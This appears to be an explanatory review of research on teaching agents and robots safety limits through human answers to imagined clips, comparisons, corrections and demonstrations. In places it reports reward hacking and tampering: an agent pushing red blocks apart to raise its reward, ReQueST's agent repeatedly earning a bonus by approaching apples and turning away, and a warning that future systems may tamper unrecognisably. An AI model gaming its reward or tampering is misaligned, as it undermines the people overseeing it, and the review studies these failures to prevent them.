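In the navigation task, a point moves around a square. It has to reach a circular goal near the lower left corner and avoid a circular trap near the upper right. During training it starts in the lower left, close to the goal, and rarely goes near the trap. In the test it starts in the upper right and has to get around the trap.

Learning began with a few demonstrations, which contained mostly neutral positions on the way to the goal and a few good ones inside it. The reward model extrapolated that positions further up and to the right were even better, so the first high-reward queries were in the upper right corner. The simulated user labelled these positions neutral, which corrected the mistake before the agent could act on it. Later, the high-reward queries were concentrated inside the goal and the low-reward queries inside the trap. The disagreement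 queries were concentrated around the edges of both, which helped the model learn their exact shapes.

In the end, the reward model recognised 100% of unsafe positions, and the agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods asked about real movements from the training start, which were either random or followed the current reward model. Neither learned to recognise a single unsafe position, and their agents failed 75% of the time. In Leike and Reddy's chart, the crash rate of ReQueST's agent falls almost to zero while its success rate stays between about 0.6 and 0.8, so it often avoided the trap without reaching the goal.

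Reddy and colleagues designed this test so that real experience would seldom include the trap. When the agent started from the same place in training and in the test, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods and sometimes did worse. The navigation task also used no learned world model. The researchers programmed the rules of movement, and each query showed a single position, which the system could place anywhere in the square. The result is good evidence that an agent can learn where a boundary lies from labels on imagined cases, but it provides little evidence about whether a world model can learn to depict a danger the agent has never met.

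### How realistic a case should be

In Reddy and colleagues' experiments, the best value of λ differed between the three tasks. At λ = 0 the system can invent any sequence of states, while at λ = ∞ every state must be the one the world model predicts from the previous state and action.

| Task | Difference between training and test | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | The agent starts in opposite corners | 0 |
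| Handwritten digits | 5 to 9 in training, 0 to 4 in the test | intermediate |
| Car racing | none | ∞ |

Realistic cases are close to what the agent will meet when the test resembles the training, and people can understand them. If the test differs from the training, the agent needs to ask about things it would not meet in training, even if some of the cases look odd. The setup of the navigation task nearly guaranteed this need, because each query covered one step and a realistic step was at most a hundredth of the square's width, so a realistic query could never reach the trap.

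The search for racing clips at first produced incomprehensible images, even with a high λ. Reddy and colleagues solved this by starting each clip from a real image and limiting the search to mixtures of outcomes already in the world model.

In the digit task, the network that generated the digits had trained on all ten, although the classifier's training environment contained only 5 to 9. So in both tasks where asking about unfamiliar cases helped, the system could already generate those cases. A low λ lets the system use everything its world model can depict, but it can't add a danger missing from that model.

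### People judge a simulated 3D world

Rahtz and colleagues replaced the simulated users with people. Their agent saw a 3D arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, and the agent could fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors did the 160 person-hours of exploration, with instructions to look at everything and stay away from the edge. They recorded about 15,000 trajectories of up to 15 seconds. After the world model was trained on these, one contractor spent the ten hours of rating on 50-frame clips that it generated. For each clip, the contractor drew a *reward sketch*, a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum when the agent got too close to the edge. The first 500 sketches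 covered clips of random behaviour, and the other 200 covered clips that the system had optimized for high or low predicted reward.

ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than standard reinforcement learning, whose agent fell off the edge more than 900 times even in the best case. All of the falls in ReQueST's training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. But the ReQueST agent ate only two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half of its attempts.

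Rahtz and colleagues then deleted every recording that contained an unsafe state, trained a new world model, and collected new sketches. The resulting agent was about as safe as the earlier one. This is the best evidence in the study that people can teach an agent a boundary that neither has crossed. It worked because the contractors gave the lowest score to positions near the edge, and the safe recordings still included many views from there.

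They also tried the labels from 2019 instead of sketches, and the resulting agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so there were very few "good" labels to learn from, whereas a sketch also rewards getting closer to an apple. Adding sketches beyond about 250 made little difference. Rahtz and colleagues attributed most of the remaining failures to the world model, in which apples flickered in and out of view and long predictions sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. More exploration helped only up to a point, and they suspected that the network's design was the main limitation.

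Another version of the arena tested a prohibition on tampering. The distance between two red blocks determined a standard agent's reward, and the agent learned to push the blocks apart instead of collecting apples. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, because the contractors had marked getting close to a block as bad. It still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

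But ReQueST's agent found an exploit of its own. Since the sketches rewarded closeness to an apple, the best policy would have been to walk up to one and stay there. The researchers therefore added a bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it does when the agent eats an apple. The agent sometimes earned this bonus repeatedly by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. The search for high-reward clips used only the learned reward model, not the bonus rule, so it could not reveal this behaviour. Imagined cases can expose reward hacking only if the search includes everything the agent will later maximize.

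### Let the person act out the cases

Generating clips by optimization is slow. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) ran ReQueST on the racing game with a real user. Each 50-step clip took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to generate. The best ReQueST agent needed 3,675 labels on 75 clips, which meant about four hours of waiting for clips and another 102 minutes of labelling.

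They replaced the search with a person at a keyboard. The user explores the world model by driving the car, leaving the road on purpose at times, and the system cuts the recording into clips for judgment. Five minutes of driving was enough. These clips scored 25.64 on a measure of diversity, compared with 14.38 for ReQueST's. With the same kind of labels, the agent earned more reward than ReQueST's agent, although the difference might be due to chance (*p* = 0.06), and it drove on the grass about as much. It became clearly safer only when the researchers also changed the form of the answer, so that the user first said whether each of two clips was safe, and gave those answers extra weight in training.

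People are good at acting out the dangers they have in mind, but an optimizer may find dangers they haven't thought of. ReQueST's clips did cover a few kinds of situation that the user's driving had missed. Kazantzidis and colleagues think these were rare cases that the agent doesn't need to prioritize. That may be true of a racing game, but a prohibition can matter most in a rare case. They also sensibly suggest combining the two methods, with the user driving first and the system then adding a round or two of optimized clips.

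Their tests also show that a reward model can learn something other than the intended boundary. The agent coped when either the road or the grass changed colour, but it did much worse when both did. The researchers think this is because it had learned to stay on grey and avoid green.

### Clips that nobody can read

A person can judge a hypothetical case only if they can tell what it shows. Rahtz and colleagues told their contractors to sketch a zero whenever a clip was too blurred to follow, which was also the score for looking at a harmless wall. If the blur hid the edge of the arena, the reward model learned that a dangerous view was neutral.

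Kazantzidis and colleagues let people skip such questions. Two people worked through the same 600 pairs of clips, and both skipped 172 of them. Some of these showed *hallucinations*, things the world model had invented, and others were ambiguous. Skipping keeps wrong labels out of the data, but the agent learns nothing about those cases, and ambiguous cases often lie near the boundary. When the car was almost on the grass, one person skipped the clip or called it unsafe, while the other mostly called it safe. The agent that learned from the more lenient person drove slightly closer to the edge.

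When a pair included an unsafe clip and both people answered, they disagreed only about 2% of the time. The agent needs mostly correct answers to learn. In a separate test, the researchers deliberately reversed some of the answers about unsafe clips. The agent still kept to the road fairly well with up to 10% of these answers wrong, but its performance broke down above 15%.

### Dangers that give no warning

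People can label an agent's approach to the edge of an arena as increasingly dangerous without the agent ever falling off. Rahtz and colleagues contrast this with a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the robot opens its grip, and then it is too late to save it, so safe recordings show no intermediate stage that a person could label as increasingly dangerous.

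They suggest training the world model on plastic cups and hoping that it generalizes. Alternatively, the agent might stay so close to behaviour that people have approved that it never comes near the accident. The second approach would not have worked with the red blocks, because they stood on the way to the apples and the agent had to learn to steer around them.

Kazantzidis and colleagues likewise recommend using recordings of past failures or of staged, low-stakes ones, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam. They trained their own world model on 600 episodes that they drove themselves, sometimes unsafely on purpose. They report no unsafe steps during training, compared with about 50,000 steps on the grass for standard reinforcement learning, but this count excludes the recordings. For some tasks, few people can explore safely. Rahtz and colleagues mention helicopter flight, where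 twenty ordinary contractors could not share 160 hours of exploration.

### Realistic video with the wrong ending

World models have improved greatly since these experiments. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted a Google DeepMind video generator to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show as the robot moved. People watched eight-second clips and scored them as successes or failures. The researchers compared these scores with the outcomes of more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The simulator ranked eight versions of the robot's policy accurately, but it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved.

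They also looked for unsafe behaviour by editing hazards into pictures of ordinary scenes. In one clip, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the robot's gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The researchers then set up both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

This removes much of the work that Rahtz's contractors had to do. A video generator already trained on vast amounts of footage can show scissors on a laptop without anyone first exploring rooms that contain them. The system tested finished policies and did not train a reward model on people's answers, but the same clips could serve as hypothetical queries. They still had faults, such as objects that appeared from nowhere and unreliable contact with small objects. Longer clips are harder to generate. *SafeDojo* (2026), which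 trains robots entirely inside a video world model to avoid collisions, describes how errors build up as the model bases each prediction on its previous ones.

A more serious fault, and one that is hard to see, is that a world model may show a robot succeeding when its action ought to fail. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 world-model configurations on such actions, including gripping an object too weakly and letting go too early, and found that the models often made this error, which it calls *optimism bias*. Realistic video was a poor sign that a model had followed the action, and larger models were not reliably better. The likely cause is that robot training datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations.

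Optimism bias can turn a correct judgment into a *false permission*, an answer that allows something prohibited. Suppose a robot asks whether it may carry a porcelain cup with a loose grip, and the clip shows the cup arriving safely. The person correctly approves what the clip shows, but the real cup breaks. ReQueST's realism term can worsen the problem, because a world model trained mostly on successes assigns accidents a low probability, and a higher λ then makes the questions less likely to show them.

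Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tried to repair existing models. They took successful demonstrations, altered the movements by various amounts, and ran the altered versions to see which failed. They then trained the models further on the results. On one set of simulated tasks, the share of failures that a model rated as likely successes fell from 80% to between 30% and 43%. With a real robot arm and a cup, a similar measure fell from 90% to 33%.

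Part of this improvement came from predicting failure more often. In the simulated tasks, one repaired model also mistook 38% of successes for failures, up from 31%. On another set of tasks, it distinguished success from failure no better than chance. Mistaking successes for failures would lead to false prohibitions, because people would reject acts that are safe.

The kind of failure in the training data strongly affected how well a model's scores separated successes from failures. The average gap between the two was 0.124 after training on altered demonstrations, but 0.014 after training on the same number of failures from the robot's own attempts. An altered demonstration shows how a different movement from the same starting point changes the result, which a person also needs to see to judge where a boundary lies.

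Several other groups are trying to supply the missing failures. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) reports that when a grasp goes wrong, existing world models predict the result barely better than a model that assumes nothing moves. Adding simulated cases where the gripper closes but doesn't secure the object reduced the error in predicting the object by 18.0%. The benefits of simulated failures also carried over to unfamiliar objects and real video. *WorldGuide* (2026) collects failures from disturbed simulations and half-trained robot policies, and *FailureGen* (2026) uses a world model to turn a few recorded failures into many.

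With these methods, a world model needs fewer real accidents, but it still needs examples of failure. These can come from a simulator if its physics is accurate, or from a real robot if the stakes are low. According to *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), generating useful failures without any recorded ones to start from is still an open problem. For the porcelain cup, the best current answer improves on the one from 2022 by dropping many plastic or simulated cups and checking that the model's predictions carry over to porcelain.

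### Harms that people do not recognize

Even a perfect world model helps only if the person can see what is wrong. The clips in these experiments lasted a few seconds. A clip of a robot leaving a door open may end long before the cat escapes, and a person who doesn't think of the cat will call the robot's behaviour harmless. Reddy and colleagues say that a user may be unable to meaningfully judge an agent's behaviour in tasks such as managing a public transport system or choosing a series of drug treatments.

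Tampering is a harder problem. The red blocks were easy to see, and the contractors knew that the agent must not touch them. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may find ways to tamper that are dangerous because people can't recognize them. Showing people more clips would not help, since they would label the tampering good or neutral and the reward model would learn to score it the same way. Both teams suggest using AI to help people evaluate behaviour that they can't judge unaided. In one proposal, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides which made the better case. Neither team tested any of these methods with ReQueST.

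## Choose the form in which the person answers

Zhang, Durfee and Singh's robot asked for a yes or no about each feature. ReQueST asked people to label every step of a clip, and Rahtz's contractors drew curves. The form of the answer affects how much a robot learns about a boundary from one question and what mistakes it is likely to make. Suppose the hospital robot wants to know how closely it may pass a patient:

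| Form of answer | Example | What the robot learns | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on one case | Passing at 50 cm is fine | Which side of the boundary this case is on | How far away the boundary is |
| Verdict on a whole trip | Something on that trip was unsafe | At least one step crossed the boundary | Which step it was |
| Comparison | Passing at 100 cm is better than at 50 cm | Which case is safer | Whether either is permitted |
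| Directional correction | Further left | Which way to move | How far to move |
| Demonstration | A nurse pushes a trolley past the bed | One permitted route | Whether the nurse had to keep that far away |

### Comparisons need an anchor

Suppose a nurse prefers the robot to pass at 100 cm rather than 50 cm, and at 50 cm rather than 20 cm. All three distances could be permitted, or all three prohibited. Further comparisons could rank more distances, but they would never show where in the ranking the prohibited distances begin.

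Systems that learn from comparisons usually rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. For safety questions, it gives each case a cost *C*, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*C*_B − *C*_A)).

If the costs are equal, the probability is 50%. If B costs one point more, it is 73%, and if B costs three points more, it is 95%. Only the difference matters. Suppose a cost above zero means that a case is prohibited. The nurse's answers would then fit each of these three sets of costs equally well:

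| Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Permitted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2 | −1 | all |
| −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | A and B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | none |

The robot therefore needs an *anchor*, such as a verdict on one case. If the nurse permits 50 cm, the robot can rule out the last row and conclude that 100 cm is permitted too, but it still can't determine whether 20 cm is. A case exactly on the boundary would settle all three. The comparisons also have to be about safety alone, since a nurse might prefer a route because it is quicker.

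Researchers who train language models have the same problem. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds an "outside option", which lets people reject a response. The response's score is the natural logarithm of the odds that people choose it over the outside option, so a positive score means the response is acceptable. If people choose it three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the score is about 1.1.

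One anchor is not enough if the robot also needs to learn how much judgments of the same case vary. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models the quality of a response as a bell curve and proves that comparisons alone cannot determine both its average and its spread. Yes-or-no answers about two fixed thresholds can determine both. For example, if 84% of answers put a response above 0 and 50% put it above 1, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1. For a prohibition, a wide spread would indicate that a case may be acceptable on average but not to everyone.

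Comparisons can also mislead if people don't look carefully. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that when attention varies from one comparison to the next, a Bradley–Terry model can reverse people's true ranking. When attention is low, halving it cuts the information in each answer by about three-quarters.

### Which step was unsafe?

Asking for one verdict on a long trajectory saves the person work, but the agent then has to work out which step was to blame. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) offer a solution in which an evaluator watches a trajectory and calls it unsafe if the agent enters an unsafe state at any point. They chose this rule because they expect people to apply it more consistently than they would if counting unsafe states or judging by general impression.

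The obvious method is to estimate how likely each step is to be safe and multiply these probabilities together. But if each of 500 steps is 99% likely to be safe, the whole trajectory has only a 0.7% chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰). On long trajectories the product shrinks almost to zero, which makes training unstable. Chirra and colleagues instead give every step the label of its whole trajectory and train a classifier on the individual steps. With enough data, its estimate for a step approaches

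*p*(safe) = appearances in safe trajectories / all appearances.

The agent treats the step as unsafe if this is below one half. Suppose the hospital robot makes twelve trips, and the nurse calls four of them unsafe because it squeezed between two beds:

| Place | Safe trips that include it | Unsafe trips that include it | *p*(safe) | Robot's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 8 | 4 | 0.67 | safe |
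| Gap between the beds | 0 | 4 | 0 | unsafe |
| Doorway near the gap | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | unsafe (wrongly) |

If the labels are correct, an unsafe place never appears in a safe trip, so the only errors the ideal classifier can make are false prohibitions. Chirra and colleagues prove that an agent that respects the inferred limit also respects the true one, provided the labels cover every state. But false prohibitions can persist, because the agent avoids the doorway and never collects the labels that would show it is safe.

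Tests of the method covered eleven simulated control tasks and three driving tasks. In seven of the control tasks, the evaluator gave one verdict per episode of 500 or 1,000 steps and needed to judge between about 650 and 4,200 episodes. In one of these seven, a walking robot that had to stay below a speed limit earned 94% of the reward of the best agent that knew the true costs, and it broke the limit in 0.05% of steps. A robot with a different body, trained on the same learned costs with no new labels, did nearly as well as one trained on the true costs.

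Whole-episode verdicts did not work in every task. In the other control tasks, the agent touched small obstacles so briefly that the evaluator had to label every step. One task took 7,892 episodes of 1,000 steps each, or nearly 7.9 million labels. In the driving tasks, an untrained agent drove so badly that almost every long trajectory would have been labeled unsafe, and the agent would have learned nothing about individual steps. A program that knew the true costs supplied all the labels, and Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that people would make mistakes. A single mistaken "safe" label would break the guarantee, because a supposedly safe trip would then contain an unsafe place.

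Their method also requires knowing in advance how much total cost the agent may incur. *TraCeS* (2025) learns from verdicts on whole trajectories without this information. On most of its eight main test tasks, its agents stayed within the cost limit and did about as well as those trained with Chirra's method. Its predictions were least consistent near the boundary.

### Why comparisons can hide rare disasters

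Some limits apply to average harm, such as a limit of five collisions per trip on average for a robot. If the robot makes nine trips without a collision and one with 100, its average is 10. A model that gives the bad trip a harm score of 10 instead of 100 still ranks every trip correctly, but it puts the average at 1, which makes the robot look safe. More comparisons would hardly help, because under the Bradley–Terry model people prefer a harmless trip 99.995% of the time if the other trip's harm score is 10 points higher, and practically always if it is 100 points higher.

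Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, report that the Bradley–Terry model systematically underestimates the average cost of trajectories. This happens because one collision often leads to others, so a few trajectories have very high costs, while the model tends to infer a more symmetrical spread.

One method collects both comparisons and verdicts. It treats a verdict as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory exactly on the limit, whose cost is zero, and this anchors the cost scale. It also adds a *dead zone* of width δ above the limit, so that training pushes the costs of unsafe trajectories above δ instead of just above zero. The modeled probability that a trajectory is unsafe changes from 1 / (1 + e^−*C*) to 1 / (1 + e^−(*C* − δ)). If δ is 1 and an unsafe trajectory has a cost of 0.5, the model's probability of the correct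 verdict falls from 62% to 38%. The larger error makes training raise the cost more strongly.

Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, the dead zone gives every unsafe trajectory a higher cost. This counteracts the underestimate, but the label "unsafe" still doesn't distinguish one collision from a hundred. The right width also depends on the data. In their tests, 0.1 was too narrow and 2 made the agent too cautious. They started with 1 and let the system adjust the width until it predicted as many unsafe trajectories as the evaluator reported.

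In two of the simulated navigation tasks, the agent had to reach targets or press buttons without hitting obstacles. Each collision cost one point:

| Method | Targets: cost (limit 20) | Targets: reward | Buttons: cost (limit 40) | Buttons: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True costs known | 20.70 | 23.50 | 38.25 | 8.96 |
| With dead zone | 18.50 | 23.41 | 37.51 | 8.73 |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 26.97 | 24.26 | 50.78 | 9.01 |
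| Chirra and colleagues | 8.20 | 5.78 | 4.26 | −2.01 |

The ordinary model led to too many collisions, even though in the button task it classified slightly more trajectories correctly than the model with the dead zone (82% against 80%). Accuracy on verdicts is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will keep within an average limit. On a walking task, though, the ordinary model stayed just within the limit and earned more reward than the new method. Li and colleagues think Chirra's method was too cautious because it learned from long stretches of behaviour, the same mistake as in the doorway example.

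These experiments made learning easier than it would be in practice. Each method could ask 20,000 questions, and a program answered them without error. For the new method, 18,000 of the questions concerned trajectories from an agent that had already trained on the true costs. Nobody would have such an agent if the limit were really unknown. In a small test with human comparisons of language-model responses, the new method won 82.1% of contests on harmlessness, as judged by another language model, compared with 76.5% for a standard Bradley–Terry method.

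A limit of 20 collisions per episode still allows some collisions. If even one collision is forbidden, the robot only needs to learn whether a case is forbidden, not how much harm it involves. The dead zone is useful when some harm is unavoidable and the robot has to keep the average harm low.

### Corrections that give only a direction

A person watching a drone approach a gate may find it easier to press "down" than to rate the flight. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses only the direction of such corrections, not their size. Xie and colleagues assume that people correct a robot before it leaves the safe region, and that their corrections on average improve its balance between safety and the task. A correction therefore shows both that the robot's current plan is safe and which way it should change.

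The robot represents the unknown limit as a weighted sum of features, such as functions of its position, and starts with a range of possible values for each weight. Each correction rules out the combinations of weights that would make it a bad correction. The robot's next guess is the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining set. Because this point is near the middle of the set, the next correction will remove at least 1/*r* of the set's volume, where *r* is the number of weights, whichever direction the correction points in.

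This gives an upper bound on the number of corrections. Let *V* be the volume of the starting set and *v* the volume of a small ball of weights that would all satisfy the person. The robot needs at most

ln(*v*/*V*) / ln(1 − 1/*r*)

corrections, rounded up. If *v* is a thousandth of *V*, that means 10 corrections for two weights but 135 for twenty. Nobody knows *v* beforehand, so the designers have to choose a value, which also determines when the robot stops learning.

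If the starting range doesn't contain the true weights, the robot's guesses drift towards the edge of the range. Once the robot has used up its corrections, it checks whether its last guess is close to the edge. If so, it reports that the true weights are probably outside the range. In a simulated test, this took seven corrections. The robot in that test had the right features but too narrow a range of weights, so the test doesn't show that it would notice a missing feature, such as the cat that can escape through an open door.

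Fifteen people tried the method in two simulated games and then on a real robot arm:

| Task | Successful trials | Average corrections in successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Fly a drone through a gate | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Move a robot hand through a narrow slot | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Pour water while moving (real arm) | 84.0% | 6.9 |

Most failures happened because people gave wrong corrections. Each correction permanently removes some possibilities, so a wrong one can remove the true limit. Xie and colleagues suggest making less drastic cuts or filtering out suspicious corrections, but they didn't test either.

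The drone also learned only part of the boundary. Its targets were all above the gate, so people mostly corrected it near the top edge, and it never learned where the bottom edge was. It would probably fail if someone gave it a lower target. A robot that asks for verdicts can choose a case near the bottom edge, but one that waits for corrections learns only about the places it happens to approach.

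Corrections also require the robot to come close to danger while somebody watches. For the pouring task, the researchers sealed the nozzle of the watering can until the robot finished learning. The two games ran entirely in a simulator. People could similarly correct a robot inside a world model before it moves in the real world.

### Ask for a demonstration

A robot can also ask a person to show it how to get from one place to another. If the person takes the shortest permitted route, any detour is evidence of a limit. For example, a detour around an empty patch of floor suggests that something about that patch is forbidden, and the boundary probably lies where the path runs closest to it.

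*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) describes a system that chooses the start and goal to make the detour informative. The system estimates the boundary and its uncertainty at each point. It picks a point where the uncertainty is high, then places the start and goal so that the shortest route between them should touch the boundary there. On three simulated obstacle courses, it classified between 99.6% and 100% of sampled points correctly, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% when it chose starts and goals at random. For a simulated quadcopter, the figures were 99.2% and 94.2%.

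An optimizer that knew the true obstacles computed these demonstrations. People seldom take the shortest route, and for some tasks they can't give a demonstration at all. Chirra and colleagues mention robots whose bodies differ from a human's. A nurse who can judge whether a robot arm came too close to a patient may not know how to steer the arm.

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes a system that asks people no questions. It learns from safe expert demonstrations to predict the results of an action. It then makes small random changes to the expert's actions and predicts how much reward the altered behaviour would earn. If the expert always earns as much reward as the rules allow, any alternative that earns more must break a rule. The system labels these alternatives as forbidden without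 trying them.

In four simulated mazes, the researchers compared the forbidden area the system had learned with the true one. They divided the overlap by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match would score 1. The average score was 0.707, compared with 0.425 for the best competing method, which also had access to examples of possible violations. In five harder robot tasks, the new method led to 35% to 97% fewer violations than that competitor, but one four-legged robot still broke its limit in about 15 of every 1,000 steps.

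The reasoning assumes that the expert gets as much reward as the rules allow, that the system already knows the reward function, and that the predictions are accurate. In a simpler version of the problem, Zhang, Chou and Chiu gave the system the form of the limit and had it estimate a single number from one demonstration. The estimate was almost exactly right for three robots. For the fourth, the system put the boundary at −2.05 instead of −3, which forbade a strip of permitted ground. They link this error to a demonstration that was further from optimal.

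A demonstration, unlike a verdict, leaves the robot to guess why the person acted as they did. A nurse may steer a trolley around a carpet because it must stay clean or because the wheels stick in it. If the robot wrongly assumes that the carpet is forbidden, it may take an unnecessary detour for years. Demonstrations also give no evidence about whether an act is forbidden when the act wouldn't help with the current task. If the nurse has no reason to open the exterior door, the nurse's route doesn't show whether the robot may open it, which the robot may need to know for its next task.

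Imagined alternatives could also be useful as questions. Each one is a case that would earn more reward but that the expert apparently avoided, so the robot would learn from a person's verdict whether the expert was obeying a rule. Zhang, Chou and Chiu label these cases automatically, but the robot could instead show a clip of itself crossing the nurse's carpet and ask whether that would be acceptable.

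## Choose the question that tells the most

An agent can usually generate far more questions than a person has time to answer, so it needs a way to compare them before asking any. A good question should have an answer that the agent can't predict but the person can easily give.

### Information gain in bits

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. If the probability of a yes is *p*, the entropy of a yes-or-no answer is

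*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This is 1 bit if yes and no are equally likely, 0.72 bits if one of them has a probability of 80%, and zero if the answer is certain. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write *information gain* as a difference between two such uncertainties:

information gain = the system's uncertainty about the answer − the person's own uncertainty when answering.

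The system calculates its own uncertainty about the answer from its predictions, averaged over all its hypotheses about what the person wants. It calculates the person's uncertainty by supposing that each hypothesis is true in turn, working out how unpredictable the answer would still be, and averaging the results. Subtracting the second uncertainty from the first gives the expected fall in the system's uncertainty about what the person wants.

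| Question | System's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone would answer at random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Splits the hypotheses evenly, and the person is always right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Splits the hypotheses evenly, and the person is right 80% of the time | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 99% of the hypotheses predict a yes, and the person is always right | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |

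In the speed-limit example, the second row is for asking whether 51 cm/s is acceptable, and the last row is for asking about 2 cm/s. Finding one limit among 100 takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, so it takes at least seven yes-or-no questions to guarantee finding it.

A system that chose questions only by its own uncertainty would waste questions. *Beyond Labels* (2026) gives the example of asking people to label a neutral word such as "table". The system can't predict the label, mainly because people label such words inconsistently, and more answers won't change that.

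The system also has to estimate the person's uncertainty before they answer. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), which fits vibration patterns to a user's taste, assumes a fixed level of noise when it chooses a question. A wrong assumption can make a question look much better than it is. If the system assumes people answer with 95% accuracy, an evenly split question appears to yield 0.71 bits, but it yields only 0.28 bits if their accuracy is 80%.

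### One rare case can separate two value systems

Reddy and colleagues illustrate an informative question with the trolley problem. A train is heading down a track, and the conductor can let it continue or divert it onto another. A consequentialist wants as few people as possible to come to harm. A deontologist, in this example, objects to diverting the train towards anyone. Suppose the system considers the two value systems equally likely and asks what the conductor should do:

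| People on the current track | People on the other track | Consequentialist | Deontologist | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | divert | divert | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | continue | continue | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | continue | continue | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | divert | continue | 1 |

One answer about the last case will show which value system the person holds, which a thousand labels on ordinary experience won't do if that experience contains only cases like the first three.

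Ordinary cases can also mislead people who design rewards by hand. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes Alice, who adjusts the reward for a flight-booking agent until it picks the best of its training flights. That flight costs $7, leaves in the daytime and has no stops. Alice would pay $3 to avoid an overnight flight, but she forgets to include this preference in the reward because the agent never wrongly chose one in training. Later it books a cheap overnight flight. Her finished design showed only which training flight was best, and several sets of preferences would have led to the same choice.

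Their system instead offers Alice two reward functions, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but her choice of the $8 one shows that she minds flying overnight. Learning a boundary requires the same kind of question, because an agent that compares only good options learns little about the bad ones.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated people. After as few as five questions, choosing from small random sets of reward functions led to better behaviour in new situations than choosing once from the full set. Selecting the sets for information gain improved the results further. Large sets did better at first because they quickly revealed roughly what the person wanted, but small ones were needed later to distinguish between the less attractive options. The method can't learn about a feature that is missing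 from the training environment, because no choice there depends on it.

### Why splitting the hypotheses in half is not enough

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with *volume removal*, then a popular way to choose questions. The system gives each hypothesis a weight and, when the person answers, multiplies that weight by the probability of the answer if the hypothesis were true. Volume removal selects the question that should remove the most weight.

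Suppose the person chooses between clips A and B, and the system's average prediction is that they will choose A with probability *p*. Choosing A would remove 1 − *p* of the total weight, and choosing B would remove *p*. The expected loss is therefore

*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*),

which is largest, at one half, when *p* is one half. Two identical clips reach this maximum, because the person chooses between them at random whatever they want. Every hypothesis loses half its weight, so their relative weights stay the same and the system has learned nothing.

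| Question | Expected volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical clips | 0.5 | 0 |
| Even split, person right 80% of the time | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Even split, person always right | 0.5 | 1 |

Volume removal can't distinguish these three questions. Bıyık and colleagues explain that it works in practice only because the search for the best question usually gets stuck before it reaches two identical clips. Even then, the chosen question may be very hard to answer. If a household robot's ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 m/s, a robot using volume removal may ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s. This question splits the range in half, but few people could tell the two speeds apart.

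They tested both methods on an abstract control problem and on simulations of a car on a highway, a device that tosses objects into baskets, and a robot arm that reaches past obstacles. For each task, they simulated 100 users with random preferences. The information gain method learned the preferences faster in all four tasks, and users gave fewer wrong answers to its questions, especially the early ones.

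Fifteen people then tried the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve worked with a real robot arm. In each setting, each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced which question. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings (*p* < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, but this difference was statistically significant only in the two simulations. After those simulations, they preferred the behaviour learned from the information-gain questions (*p* < 0.05).

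Letting people answer "about equal" also helps. The researchers' model includes a smallest difference that people can notice. With the value they chose for it, the model predicts that a person will say "about equal" 46% of the time for two identical clips and 10% of the time when one clip is worth three points more. In simulation, this option reduced wrong answers, and in three of the four tasks the "about equal" answers themselves improved learning.

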